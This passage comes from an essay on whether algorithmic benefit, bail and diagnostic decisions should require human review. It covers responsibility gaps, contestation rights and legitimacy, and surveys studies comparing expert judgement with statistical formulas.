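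She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish infers that people are more likely to blame an operator right after a dramatic accident, and when the operator could see that something was wrong.

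Wrong refusals of benefits usually come to light slowly, as the overdoses did, so reviewers may avoid press coverage. But if a reviewer signs each refusal, a manager looking for someone to discipline will know whom to blame. Elish studied a few famous accidents and how the public saw them, so her work explains how misplaced blame arises but doesn't measure how common it is.

Whether it is fair to hold a reviewer responsible depends on what she could have known and done. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a security system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard watches the video, sees no weapon and takes no action. The video gives him his own evidence to weigh against the system's output. A benefits reviewer who sees only a score and has four minutes for each case has no comparable evidence. If she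 approves a wrong refusal, the agency can blame her, but that doesn't close the culpability gap, because by Matthias's own standard she lacked control too.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) applies its title to claims that a system has a "human in the loop" when the person has no evident effect on its decisions. It recommends asking what effect the person has and whether there is evidence of it. It also quotes the policy scholar Ben Green, who warns that human oversight policies let agencies "shirk accountability" for the harm that flawed algorithms cause. Green would rather make agencies justify their use of a system.

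### Critics of the gap

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich disputes the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. He argues that people can be responsible because they are in command, even if they don't carry out each action. The same reasoning applies to the director of a benefits agency, who decides whether to use the model and can switch it off. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that the harm a machine causes is either no one's fault, as with some accidents, or indirectly the fault of people such as its designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real problem is machines that expose people to unacceptable risk.

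Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a more cautious position that Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller put forward in 2016. Simpson and Müller admit that AI may leave some harm with nobody to blame, but point out that society accepts this when a bridge collapses, as long as the builders took all reasonable precautions. They conclude that engineers should make AI as safe as is technically feasible, limiting both the total risk and the risk to each individual. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but reply that the argument comes close to begging the question, because what counts as reasonable care is known for bridges but still disputed for AI.

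In the benefits case, the critics seem right that somebody is responsible for the policy. Claimants can fairly ask the director why she accepts more wrong refusals than officials would make in order to have fewer improper payments. If she can justify this trade-off, though, perhaps nobody is to blame for any particular wrong refusal in the way that the careless clerk was.

How much this matters depends on what blame is for. If it is meant to compensate victims and encourage care, making the agency pay for every wrong refusal may work as well or better. But people also want to know whether somebody wronged them, and an agency is an awkward target for that kind of blame. Bovens notes that most European countries exempted public bodies from criminal liability, at least when he wrote.

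John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, every option leaves someone with a legitimate complaint. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients faces such a choice, and may feel guilty whatever she does. Danaher thinks that delegating some of these choices to machines could spare people a burden they shouldn't always have to carry.

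Susienka would object that someone ought to carry the burden, out of respect for the patient who goes without. It's also unclear how much of the burden delegation removes, since whoever sets the machine's priorities has made the tragic choice in advance, though without facing either patient. And the argument doesn't extend to the housing claim, because the claimant is either eligible or she isn't, and refusing her if she is eligible would be a mistake rather than a tragic choice.

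### What a contest requires

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, observe that American proposals for regulating AI rely mostly on controls over whole systems, many applied before anyone uses the system. They argue for adding an individual right to contest decisions, modelled on due process. An audit may reveal that a model is wrong about 5% of eligible claimants, but it probably won't reveal what an individual claimant already knows, such as that the savings in their account belong to their mother.

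To contest the refusal, she first needs to be notified that the agency has made a decision and that she can challenge it. *Challenging the Machine*, from Stanford's security research centre CISAC, adds that the opportunity to challenge a government decision must suit the abilities and circumstances of the person using it. A complete notice that she can't understand would fail this test.

The applicant also needs to know why she was refused housing. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) report in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* that Kaminski and Urban call contestation without an explanation a "meaningless endeavor". This is slightly too strong, since the tribunal corrected the refusal without understanding the model. But she brought her bank statements only because she knew the problem was her savings.

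Metikoš and van Domselaar distinguish general explanations of how a system works from specific explanations of one result. ADELE, a tool for predicting the outcome of court cases in Italy and Bulgaria, gives only a general explanation. INACIA, a Brazilian system that uses a language model to sort cases by their legal merits, gives reasons for each result. But those reasons may sound plausible without being faithful to how the system reached the result.

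Whether someone challenging an automated decision needs a faithful explanation depends on her complaint. If the stated reason is that her savings are too high, she can refute it with evidence, regardless of how the model reached its decision. If she suspects that the model penalised her for living in a poor neighbourhood, a plausible story about savings would mislead her. Agencies could avoid the problem by using simpler models, but this may reduce accuracy. Metikoš and van Domselaar argue that how much accuracy to give up depends on why contestation matters. A simpler model that makes more errors than appeals can correct is unjustified if contestation matters only because it corrects errors, but may be justified if contestation matters because litigants deserve respect.

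A person contesting an automated decision also needs a reviewer with the power to consider facts that the system's form has no place for, and to depart from the system's result because of them. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* retells a case in which an assessor visited a disabled person to decide on care at home. The form had a question about foot problems, and the assessor entered that there were none, because the person was an amputee. Running the software again on the same answers would have produced the same result.

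Finally, there has to be a remedy. For the housing claimant, this means paying the benefit and the arrears, and correcting the record so that the claimant isn't refused again next year for the same reason. *Challenging the Machine* also notes that one person's challenge can uncover an error that affects many others. If the agency pays only the people who complain, it wastes this information.

A second program could replace a human reviewer in checking a date or an account balance, provided it doesn't rely on the same faulty data as the first. Deciding that a rule doesn't fit a case is harder, because it requires understanding what the rule is for. A capable language model might manage this, and if it made fewer mistakes than human reviewers, the need to correct errors would be no reason to insist on a human.

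Accountability is a reason to keep a human in at least the final stage. If the agency buys the program that hears complaints against it and can adjust the program's settings, the agency is judging its own conduct. A person independent of the agency must be able to overrule it and make it change, and the claimant must be able to reach that person without great difficulty. Accountability doesn't require a person at every earlier stage, though Waldron's and Susienka's arguments about dignity might, if they are right about what respect involves.

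The arguments for contestation do not support mandatory review, because a contest begins only when someone objects. But the people worst hit by a wrong refusal may be too ill, busy or frightened to object. Metikoš and van Domselaar favour judging a right to an explanation by whether people can use it in practice. By that standard, an agency whose claimants rarely appeal should check a sample of its refusals before concluding they were correct.

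### The right to decide

An agency that uses a predictive model to make decisions could answer for its mistakes and correct them promptly, and still lack the right to decide that way. The philosopher David Estlund raised a general version of this problem against people who think experts should rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know better than her neighbour what he should eat, but that doesn't give her the authority to decide what he eats. Similarly, a model's accuracy doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule by it.

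Danaher applied this idea to algorithms in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). By "algocracy" he means a system of government in which algorithms structure and constrain what people do. He holds that public decisions are legitimate only if the people subject to them can take part in the procedure and understand its reasoning well enough to accept or reject it. As officials rely more on systems that few people can follow, citizens lose this ability, even if the decisions get better. Danaher doubts that society can simply resist such systems. He also doubts that measures such as human review can fully repair the damage, since a reviewer who can't follow the system's reasoning can't help citizens follow it.

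Most citizens can't follow tax law or monetary policy, but lawyers and economists outside government can, and they can tell everyone else when officials have made a mistake. When officials rely on an opaque model, even these experts may be unable to identify mistakes.

The philosopher Seth Lazar develops this concern in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024). He argues that people who govern must exercise their power in a way that lets reasonably competent members of the community determine whether it is legitimate. They therefore owe the whole community, not only the person refused, an explanation of their decisions and the computational tools behind them. The housing claimant needs to know about her savings, while the public needs to know who chose the model, what it was meant to achieve and whom it tends to refuse wrongly.

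Defenders of automation can reply that software doesn't govern anyone. If a legislature sets a savings limit and software checks claimants' accounts against it, the legislature has made the decision. This seems right for rules that officials have written out in full. Even then, programmers have to settle whatever the policy leaves vague, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn that in doing so they may usurp the authority to make policy. A rule also isn't legitimate just because officials chose it. Officials chose the income-averaging method behind Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised welfare debts unlawfully.

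The reply is less convincing when a model learns its rule from data. Officials choose what it should predict and how high a score leads to refusal. But perhaps nobody decided that moving house twice in a year should count against a claimant, and perhaps nobody knows that it does. With a statute, by contrast, anyone can read the text and campaign against it, even if the legislators who voted for it hadn't read it. Officials could come closer to having written a learned rule themselves by approving the list of facts the model may use, publishing how each affects the result and rejecting any they wouldn't defend in public. They would have to do this for the rule itself, because a reviewer who overturns one claimant's refusal leaves the rule in force for everyone else.

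## The argument against mandatory review: more wrong decisions

A reviewer who can correct a wrong refusal can also spoil a decision that was right. Critics of mandatory review argue as follows:

1. On some class of cases, the system makes fewer errors than the people who would review it.
2. Reviewers pull the results towards their own judgement, and so add more errors than they remove.
3. The people who write the rule know this.
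4. So by requiring review they knowingly cause wrong decisions about people whom the system would have treated correctly.
5. Nobody should do that without a reason strong enough to justify the harm.

If mandatory review leads to more wrong decisions, then it needs a justification. A legislature that raises a speed limit also foresees extra deaths, and few people think this alone makes the higher limit wrong. To rule out mandatory review altogether, critics also have to show that dignity, accountability and legitimacy are not strong enough reasons for it.

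### From clinical prediction to a moral charge

The argument comes from psychology. In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl compared clinical judgement, in which an expert combines information in her head, with mechanical or actuarial prediction, in which a fixed formula combines the same information. They concluded that the formula generally did at least as well, and that clinicians who were free to depart from it did so too often. William Grove, who also wrote with Meehl, remarked that ignoring the question of which prediction to follow neglects beneficence, the duty to act for the patient's good. The philosophers Bishop and Trout think experts would sometimes do better to follow a formula simple enough for a clever eight-year-old to work out.

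Grove and Meehl explain why a good override is easier to imagine than to make. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but the researcher then learns that he has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. She should obviously ignore the formula, because anyone can see the cast and everyone knows how it would affect his plans. A parole board's hunch about a prisoner is neither as easy to verify nor as clearly connected to what the prisoner will do.

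They also point out that the expert and the formula are right equally often when the two agree. So if the expert is less accurate overall on a yes-or-no question, she must be wrong more often than right when the two disagree. Experts overlook this because they think of the formula's mistakes they could have prevented, and not of the mistakes they would have made by overriding it when it was right.

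This doesn't quite establish that review adds errors. Many disagreements arise because experts weigh the same facts inconsistently, not because they have an exception in mind. Grove and Meehl concede that deliberate exceptions might be right more often than not, and that the other disagreements could be hiding the benefit. They knew of no study that had checked. Reviewers who are less accurate than a system could therefore still improve its decisions, if they stepped in only when they could point to something like a broken leg. Experiments in which people see the system's output can test whether real reviewers are that restrained.

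### The argument in numbers

Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year. All the figures in this example are invented. The system alone gets 4% of claims wrong, or 4,000 claims. When officials review every claim, the error rate rises to 6%, or 6,000 claims. Mandatory review has added 2,000 errors, one for every 50 claims reviewed.

That is a net figure. The reviewers might have corrected 1,000 of the system's 4,000 errors and wrongly reversed 3,000 of its 96,000 correct decisions, leaving 1,000 people with reason to thank them and 3,000 with reason to complain. Reviewing yes-or-no decisions adds errors whenever fewer than half of the overrides are right, and in this example only a quarter are.

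Suppose the agency reviews only the claims of people who ask, and 10% do. If the system and the reviewers err at the same rates as before, errors among these 10,000 people rise from 400 to 600. That is 200 extra errors instead of 2,000, though still one for every 50 people reviewed. But the people who bear the extra risk chose it. If the agency told them that review would raise their chance of a wrong decision from 4% to 6%, they are like a patient who turns down the treatment with the best odds. A critic who respects people's choices can still object to the expense of review, but has little reason to object to the harm.

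### When someone else pays

This answer fails when the error falls on a third party. Suppose a system recommends detaining a defendant, he asks a judge to review the recommendation, and the judge releases the defendant, who then injures a stranger. The stranger, unlike the defendant, never accepted the risk of a mistaken review. Huq thinks a right to a human decision appeals to people partly because they overlook such harms. He points out that mistaken welfare decisions can harm third parties too, since money paid to an ineligible claimant could have gone to someone in need.

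Defenders of mandatory review can reply that the state itself wrongs a defendant when it jails him needlessly, whereas a crime he commits after release is his own doing. Many people think this difference matters, and it helps explain why courts would rather acquit a guilty person than convict an innocent one. But if needless detention is the worse error, officials could make the system recommend detention less often. The difference doesn't show that defendants need a judge to review the recommendation. Mandatory review also harms some defendants, because judges will jail some people whom the system would have released, and those people didn't ask for a review either.

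### Noise and bias

In *Governing by Algorithm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2022) gives reasons to expect the system to do better. Algorithms don't use mental shortcuts, so they can avoid the resulting biases. They are also free of noise, his term for unwanted variation between people who judge the same case. In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, he applies this to research on bail. Judges do badly with the highest-risk defendants, which he attributes to "Current Offense Bias", a tendency to give too much weight to the present charge. Some judges are also stricter than others, and not only towards dangerous defendants. According to the estimates he reports, the strictest judges could prevent as much crime while jailing 48.2% as many people.

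Even unbiased reviewers would bring noise back if they differed in strictness, because a claimant's payments would then depend on who reviewed her file. Huq gives an example from federal sentencing. Judges had to follow guidelines that worked much like a simple algorithm until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. One study he cites found that differences between judges then doubled, so a defendant might get six more months because he was assigned a harsh judge. Huq concedes that disparity alone doesn't prove an arrangement is flawed, since deciding which disparities are unwarranted requires a view about why we punish. The example is better evidence that discretion adds noise than that it adds errors.

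Sunstein's support for algorithms is conditional. He warns that they can perpetuate discrimination that has shaped their inputs or the outcome they predict. According to The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), he recommends benefit-cost tests to find out where they are worth using. But he thinks the moral case for using an algorithm starts to look very strong when lives are at stake and the algorithm reduces noise and bias.

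### A right to a better machine

Huq raises the possibility that the state can give people too much process, whereas lawyers usually ask how much it owes them. He uses "undue process", a phrase from the legal scholar Adam Samaha, to mean a procedural step that does more harm than good, and thinks human review of a good system may be an example. He would rather give people a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision".

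In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the people scored at 20% risk go on to do the thing predicted. Huq uses the term more broadly. He says the system must also avoid flawed training data, meet the industry's common standards of performance, and respect due process, privacy and equality. He calls the idea tentative and leaves most of the detail for later work.

Huq says more about enforcement in Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*. Under the right he favours, a person would complain that the system is faulty, not that it got her own case wrong. An auditor or ombudsman would examine the system's error rate and who suffers from the errors, and its designer would have to justify it by comparison with the best technology available. Huq distrusts individual appeals partly because of who makes them. In 2020, when the pandemic stopped exams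 for the International Baccalaureate and British A-levels, statistical predictions helped to set students' grades. Huq argues that if students could appeal individually, wealthier families would be more likely to do so, including some whose children's low grades were correct.

In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, the administrative law scholar Cary Coglianese endorses Huq's position. He writes that if machines work better along the relevant dimensions, there is at least a prima facie case against a right to a worse decision from a human. He thinks people may eventually demand a right to have a machine decide. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, had already likened human judgement to a kind of algorithm and argued that officials should ask whether the human or digital kind works better, rather than whether the digital one is perfect. They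 also told officials to consider digital systems case by case and adopt them only where they would demonstrably improve on current practice.

It isn't clear what Huq's right would do for Catherine Taylor, whom the background check flagged by mistake. He answers that an error is not in itself a wrong, because even the criminal standard of proof allows for some wrongful convictions. But allowing for errors in advance is different from leaving a known error in place. An audit might eventually fix the data that caused Taylor's problem, but she would still have needed somewhere to live in the meantime.

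Huq's right also depends on somebody enforcing it. He gives the example of MiDAS, which Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. Between 2013 and 2015, it flagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent by algorithm alone, and about 85% of them were not. When people worked with the system, about 44% of the flagged claims were not fraudulent, which Huq says is little better than flipping a coin. The two groups of claims may have differed, and the figures leave out any fraud that went undetected. Still, a claimant facing a large penalty would have had good reason to want a person involved. If nobody independent has checked a system's accuracy, legislators can't know that human review will make its decisions worse, so they can't fairly be accused of knowingly adding errors.

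### More errors, but less serious ones

Some defenders of review deny that the system is better in the sense that matters. Debevoise & Plimpton, a law firm, imagines a dermatologist and a machine that each classify 90% of moles correctly but make different mistakes. If a patient has a biopsy whenever either classifies a mole as cancerous, the total number of errors rises, because more people have needless biopsies. But fewer cancers go undetected, so patients are better off. By the same reasoning, review would be worthwhile in the worked example if the average error that reviewers corrected was more than three times as bad as the average error they introduced.

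The dermatologist in this example cannot overrule the machine when it flags a patient for biopsy. The firm uses the case to argue against always letting the human prevail, because she would then cancel some biopsies that the machine had correctly recommended. If the only problem is that a system treats serious and minor errors alike, its designers can make it more cautious without adding a human reviewer. A reviewer is worth having when she catches serious errors that a more cautious system would still miss, as a dermatologist might because she knows the patient's family history.

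### Reviewing only refusals

An agency could also let reviewers reverse refusals and nothing else. Review could then never cause a wrongful refusal, and any error it added would be a payment to someone ineligible. This version denies that review has to add errors at all. In the worked example, reviewers corrected 25% of the system's wrong decisions and spoiled 3.125% of its right ones. If they keep to those rates, and *e* is the share of a group's decisions that the system gets wrong, they break even when

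0.25 × e = 0.03125 × (1 − e)

which gives an *e* of one-ninth. In any group where the system is wrong more often than that, the same reviewers reduce the number of errors. Few systems worth using are so bad overall, but their refusals can be. The system in the opening section's invented table refuses 230 claims in every 1,000, and 50 of those refusals are wrong, which is more than one in five.

Huq rejects even this narrower kind of review. He says that besides the Catherine Taylors there will be "Elizabeth Taylors", people the system rightly refused who appeal anyway. If reviewers can't tell the two groups apart, they will reverse far more than 3% of the correct refusals. He adds that when the law fixes in advance which facts count, a claimant has no new kind of fact to offer. He also says that correcting cases one at a time lets an agency tolerate bad data.

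The worry about unfounded appeals is serious, and only records of actual reversals could settle it. The other worries are weaker. Unlike appeals, a review of every refusal doesn't favour people with the money or knowledge to appeal. And even if the law fixes which facts count, the agency can have one of them wrong, as it did in Taylor's case. For bail, however, if a review can only lead to release, third parties bear all the errors it adds.

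### Rights against totals

Other defenders accept the extra errors in order to treat people properly. They think a right to a hearing limits what the state may do to reduce the total number of errors, much as a right not to be tortured holds even when torture would prevent greater harm. If they are right, the rule can be justified even if the fourth step of the critics' argument is true.

But the people whom reviewers harm also have claims against the same state. The state wrongs a family when an official misreads a file that the system had read correctly and the family loses its benefit. So a defender of the right has to say that refusing someone a hearing is worse than wrongly refusing her benefit after one. That may be plausible for a prison sentence, where Susienka's concern about recognition is strongest, but it is much harder to believe about a routine check of someone's savings.

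Grove and Meehl go further and argue that concern for dignity favors the more accurate method. They consider a clinician who objects that statistical prediction treats a patient as an object and spoils an "I–Thou" relationship. They reply, following Thomas Aquinas, that to care about someone is to will her good, which here means making the decision most likely to benefit her. They add that a clinician who picks the less accurate method because it feels warmer is using the patient for his own emotional ends, and Kant's ethics forbids treating people merely as means. This argument works against a clinician who is protecting his own feelings, but not against a claimant who wants a hearing for herself.

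Their other reply, which is more useful for designing institutions, is to separate reaching a decision from dealing with the person. They note that a doctor can choose penicillin because of the statistics and still be kind to the patient. An official could likewise listen to a claimant, enter what she says as new information, and leave the decision to the system. Waldron might accept this as a hearing if the system could really consider her account. Susienka would not, because no person would be responsible for the result.

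### Victims nobody can name

The extra errors may also be easier to accept because nobody can say in advance who will suffer them. A claimant whom the agency refuses to hear is an identifiable victim who can tell her story to a newspaper or a legislative committee. The 2,000 people in the worked example are statistical victims, known only as a number. Even afterwards, a person whom a reviewer wrongly refused will probably blame the reviewer rather than the rule requiring review. Huq warns that a story like Taylor's can mislead, because policy should depend on the whole mix of errors.

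A loss is just as large when nobody can name the person who suffered it. Whether that person can be named also depends partly on record-keeping. If the agency stores what the system would have decided, an auditor can list every override and, once the facts are known, identify the people who would have fared better without review. When legislators are still choosing between policies, the people whom the system would wrongly refuse can't be named yet either.

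A better version of the defence compares what each person gains and loses instead of adding up errors across people. If the review includes a hearing, each of the 100,000 claimants gets a hearing and an extra two-in-a-hundred chance of a wrong decision. A claimant could reasonably think this a fair exchange. The defence doesn't work for bail, where the defendant gets the hearing but strangers bear part of the risk. It also doesn't help claimants who would rather have the more accurate decision, which they could choose if review were optional.

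### The cost of waiting

Error rates don't measure how long review takes. At four minutes a file, reviewing 100,000 claims takes about 6,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for four people. At half an hour a file, which gives the reviewer a better chance of noticing a problem, it takes 50,000 hours, or a year's work for about thirty people. If the agency doesn't hire them, claims pile up. Coglianese notes that people already wait years for some administrative decisions. Debevoise & Plimpton gives credit card fraud as a case where even a short delay does harm, so the machine should block the card at once and a person can unblock it later if necessary.

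Delay therefore usually strengthens the critics' case, because waiting can harm claimants even when reviewers make no mistakes. The harm depends largely on whether claimants are paid while they wait. A new applicant waits without money, but a recipient whose payments continue until someone has reviewed the decision to stop them, as *Goldberg v. Kelly* required, loses nothing by waiting and may gain. An agency could also pay immediately whenever the system approves a claim and hold only the refusals for review. In the opening section's invented agency, 77% of claimants would then not wait at all.

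## Studies comparing expert judgement with statistical formulas

The argument against mandatory review starts from the claim that a formula makes fewer errors than the people who would review its predictions. Psychologists have tested such claims for almost a century, mostly with one design. Researchers gather cases whose outcomes they know or will soon learn. An expert predicts each outcome by clinical judgement, a formula predicts it from the same information, and the researchers check both predictions against what happened.

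The requirement that the expert and the formula have the same information is loose in practice. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), Grove and Meehl accepted studies in which the expert knew more than the formula, as was the case in most of them, but rejected any in which the formula used facts the expert didn't have. Unequal information therefore can't explain why the formula did better in a study, though it might explain why the expert did.

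### Parolees, students and psychiatric patients

Perhaps the earliest comparison dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 people released on parole from three Illinois prisons. His formula took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age, type of crime and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the formula at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, which would inflate their accuracy if those cases were the hard ones.

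In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test and the student's high school record. The counsellors also had personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's less well.

Meehl collected about 20 studies comparing expert judgement with statistical formulas in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). The formula did at least as well as the expert in all but one, and a later correction to that study's statistics changed its result to a tie.

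Meehl's conclusion was about how people combine information, not how well they observe. In a study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, for example, a formula added up 30 items, many of them psychiatrists' impressions, including whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The formula correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatrists identified 52%. For patients who didn't improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. Even these speculative impressions were more useful when a formula added them up. So a hospital or agency could rely on people to observe a case and still leave the prediction to a formula.

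### The count of 136 studies

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by Grove and four colleagues, was a much larger review, covering 136 studies in psychology and medicine with outcomes from diagnoses to parole violations. The formula was substantially more accurate in 63 studies, the two methods were about equal in 65, and the expert was substantially more accurate in 8. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts.

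The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. In their earlier summary of the same project, Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and to the experts' extra information. They also found that neither long experience nor more training made much difference to how well experts did compared with formulas.

A tie in this count can still matter in practice. Grove and Meehl counted a study as a win only if the gap was at least as large as that between hit rates of 50% and 60%, on a scale that adjusts for how high the rates are. In the opening section's invented example, the benefits system is right 93% of the time and the officials 90%. That would count as a tie, although the system makes 30 fewer wrong decisions per 1,000 claims. Some ties could also be small advantages for experts.

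In the 2000 study, experts did worse relative to the formulas when the information included a clinical interview. This finding bears on hearings, which people often defend as a way of getting decisions right. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Supreme Court thought a paper file was a poor basis for judging who is telling the truth. But if meeting a claimant mostly gives an official an impression to weigh against the file, the meeting may do little for accuracy and may even reduce it.

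This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Studies with interviews may differ from studies without them in other ways, and a wider gap between expert and formula doesn't prove that the experts would have done better without the interview. A hearing can also correct factual errors, which a psychiatric interview usually doesn't do. If the housing claimant brings bank statements to show that the savings belong to her mother, the correction would improve a formula's decision as much as an official's. The argument that hearings improve accuracy is therefore stronger when it relies on correcting the record than when it relies on officials being good judges of character.

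In *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006) found a similar but modest advantage for statistical methods in mental health. They drew 92 comparisons from 67 studies, and in the most rigorous group the statistical methods were 13% more accurate. They called the evidence for these methods "not overwhelming" and urged moderation on both sides. The gap was smaller when clinicians knew how common the outcome was among people in general (the base rate). Some of the experts' disadvantage may therefore come from missing information that an employer or agency could give them.

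### Hiring and admissions

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 17 studies of job applicants and students. It measured accuracy by the correlation between prediction and outcome, which is 0 for a useless prediction and 1 for a perfect one.

| Outcome predicted | Formula | Expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
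| Promotion and advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The last row covers outcomes such as faculty evaluations and finishing a degree, and the experts' figure comes from only 161 students. A new formula also tends to fit its original sample too closely, so it predicts less well for the next group of applicants. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though the experts still didn't outperform it.

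The formula predicts job performance much better than experts do, but still poorly. Its correlation of 0.44 accounts for about 19% of the variation in performance between workers, and the experts' correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8%. An employer that switches to the formula will make better choices on average but will still turn away many people who would have done the job well, and Cen and Raghavan's warning about averages applies to those people.

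Kuncel and colleagues explain the experts' losses with the lens model, a theory of judgement from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. If the expert has no useful insight beyond the listed facts, her correlation with the outcome is

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

Here Rₑ is how well the best formula predicts the outcome, G is how closely the expert's usual way of weighing the facts matches that formula, and Rₛ is how consistently she sticks to it. Suppose these are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. Her predictions then correlate with the outcome at about 0.43. If the employer worked out her usual weights from her past decisions and applied them to every applicant, Rₛ would become 1 and the correlation would rise to 0.54. Researchers, including Lewis Goldberg in a well-known 1970 study, have repeatedly found that formulas imitating real judges predict better than the judges themselves.

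Inconsistency would be good if experts departed from their habits because they had noticed something important. The full lens model has a term for such insight, which is usually zero or very small in the research that Kuncel and colleagues cite.

### Broken legs

Experts may have almost no average advantage over formulas and still do much better in some cases. Meehl's professor in the hip cast is the standard example of a rare, decisive fact that a formula leaves out. Psychologists call such a fact a "broken leg".

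No statistical table can include every fact that might matter about a person. Grove and Meehl point out that ten yes-or-no facts divide people into 1,024 groups, many of which would contain too few people to support an estimate. They don't dismiss the problem as rare, because although each missing fact may be rare, there are many of them, and together they may affect a sizeable number of people.

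The difficulty is that experts see broken legs where there are none. An invented example shows how this can hide real insight. A formula makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and gets 70 right. An expert disagrees with it 20 times:

- In 4 of these cases she has spotted something like a hip cast, and she is right in 3.
- In the other 16 she has only weighed the usual facts differently, and she is right in 5.

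The expert is right in 8 of her disagreements with the formula and wrong in 12, so she gets 66 cases right overall, compared with the formula's 70. If she had overridden the formula only in the first 4 cases, she would have got 72 right. Banning all overrides would lose those two extra correct predictions.

In most jobs, experts have little chance to learn which of their exceptions are justified. A parole board that keeps a prisoner inside on a hunch never finds out whether he would have behaved well if released. Experts also tend to give striking details too much weight. An interviewer may ignore excellent test scores because the candidate is nervous, although nervousness is common in interviews and may have little to do with the job.

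Grove and Meehl propose teaching experts to depart from the formula only when the reason is very clear. These studies can't show whether experts could do that, because the expert and the formula usually make their predictions separately.

### Violence and reoffending

Predictions of violence matter most for bail and parole, and the older research on them was weaker than its reputation. In *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021) examined nine earlier reviews and the 46 studies of unaided judgement behind them. All the reviews that drew a conclusion favoured structured methods, but 89% of the studies had a high risk of bias.

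Only 12 of the 46 studies compared people with a risk assessment tool on the same sample. In 19, the researchers inferred a prediction from a legal decision instead of asking for one, for instance by assuming that anyone recommended for release had been judged low-risk. But an official may recommend release for other reasons, such as a shortage of beds or a belief that the prisoner has served long enough. Researchers always made the ratings that used a structured method, while working professionals usually made the unaided judgements. Some of the structured methods' apparent advantage could therefore come from the research teams' care rather than the methods themselves.

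In an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018), people recruited online read short descriptions of real defendants and predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used by American courts. But after each of their 50 predictions, they learned whether they had been right. Lin and colleagues (2020) found in a new study that tools significantly outperformed people who received no feedback, which is closer to how judges and clinicians work.

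The 2021 review led the same research group to look for better evidence. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, used only studies that compared tools directly with unaided judgement. They found 31, with 169 effect sizes and 45,673 risk judgements. The tools' total scores were more accurate than unaided judgement at predicting violent offending, sexual offending and offending of any kind. This advantage held across different populations and settings, and after the researchers allowed for the risk of bias.

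This is now the best evidence for the critics' first step in cases of violence and reoffending. It answers much of the 2021 complaint, although adjusting statistically for flawed studies is not as good as having sound ones. It also concerns total scores, which staff get by adding up the items. With some tools, an assessor considers the items and then decides on a risk level herself, and we can't infer the accuracy of that decision from a result about the total.

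A person who judges without a tool may not know the case well. Viljoen and colleagues' 2021 review describes a Texas death penalty case in which a psychiatrist who had last met the defendant 18 years earlier relied on his own judgement to call him dangerous.

### Diagnosis

Doctors do better against statistical formulas than psychologists and parole boards do. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covered 31 studies of 13 conditions, including blood clots, appendicitis and broken ankles. A diagnostic prediction rule is usually a short list of signs and symptoms that yields a score or a recommendation. The review made 46 comparisons, counting missed diagnoses separately from false alarms.

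The rule missed a smaller share of diagnoses in 2 comparisons, but it raised more false alarms in both. It missed a similar share in 36, and in 9 of these it raised fewer false alarms. It missed a larger share in the remaining 8.

Sanders and colleagues think most of the differences come from thresholds, meaning how likely a disease has to be before someone acts on it. A doctor who sends more patients for scans will miss fewer clots and order more needless scans. A rule that sends fewer may be no better or worse at distinguishing patients who have clots from those who don't. Choosing between the doctor and the rule then depends on how bad each kind of error is, as it did for the invented benefits agency.

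Most of these studies had a high or unclear risk of bias on at least two counts. Researchers often applied the rule to old records and may have known the diagnosis, which would favour the rule. On the other hand, in some studies of sore throats and ankle injuries, the doctors probably knew that every patient would be tested anyway, so they could risk saying that nothing was wrong.

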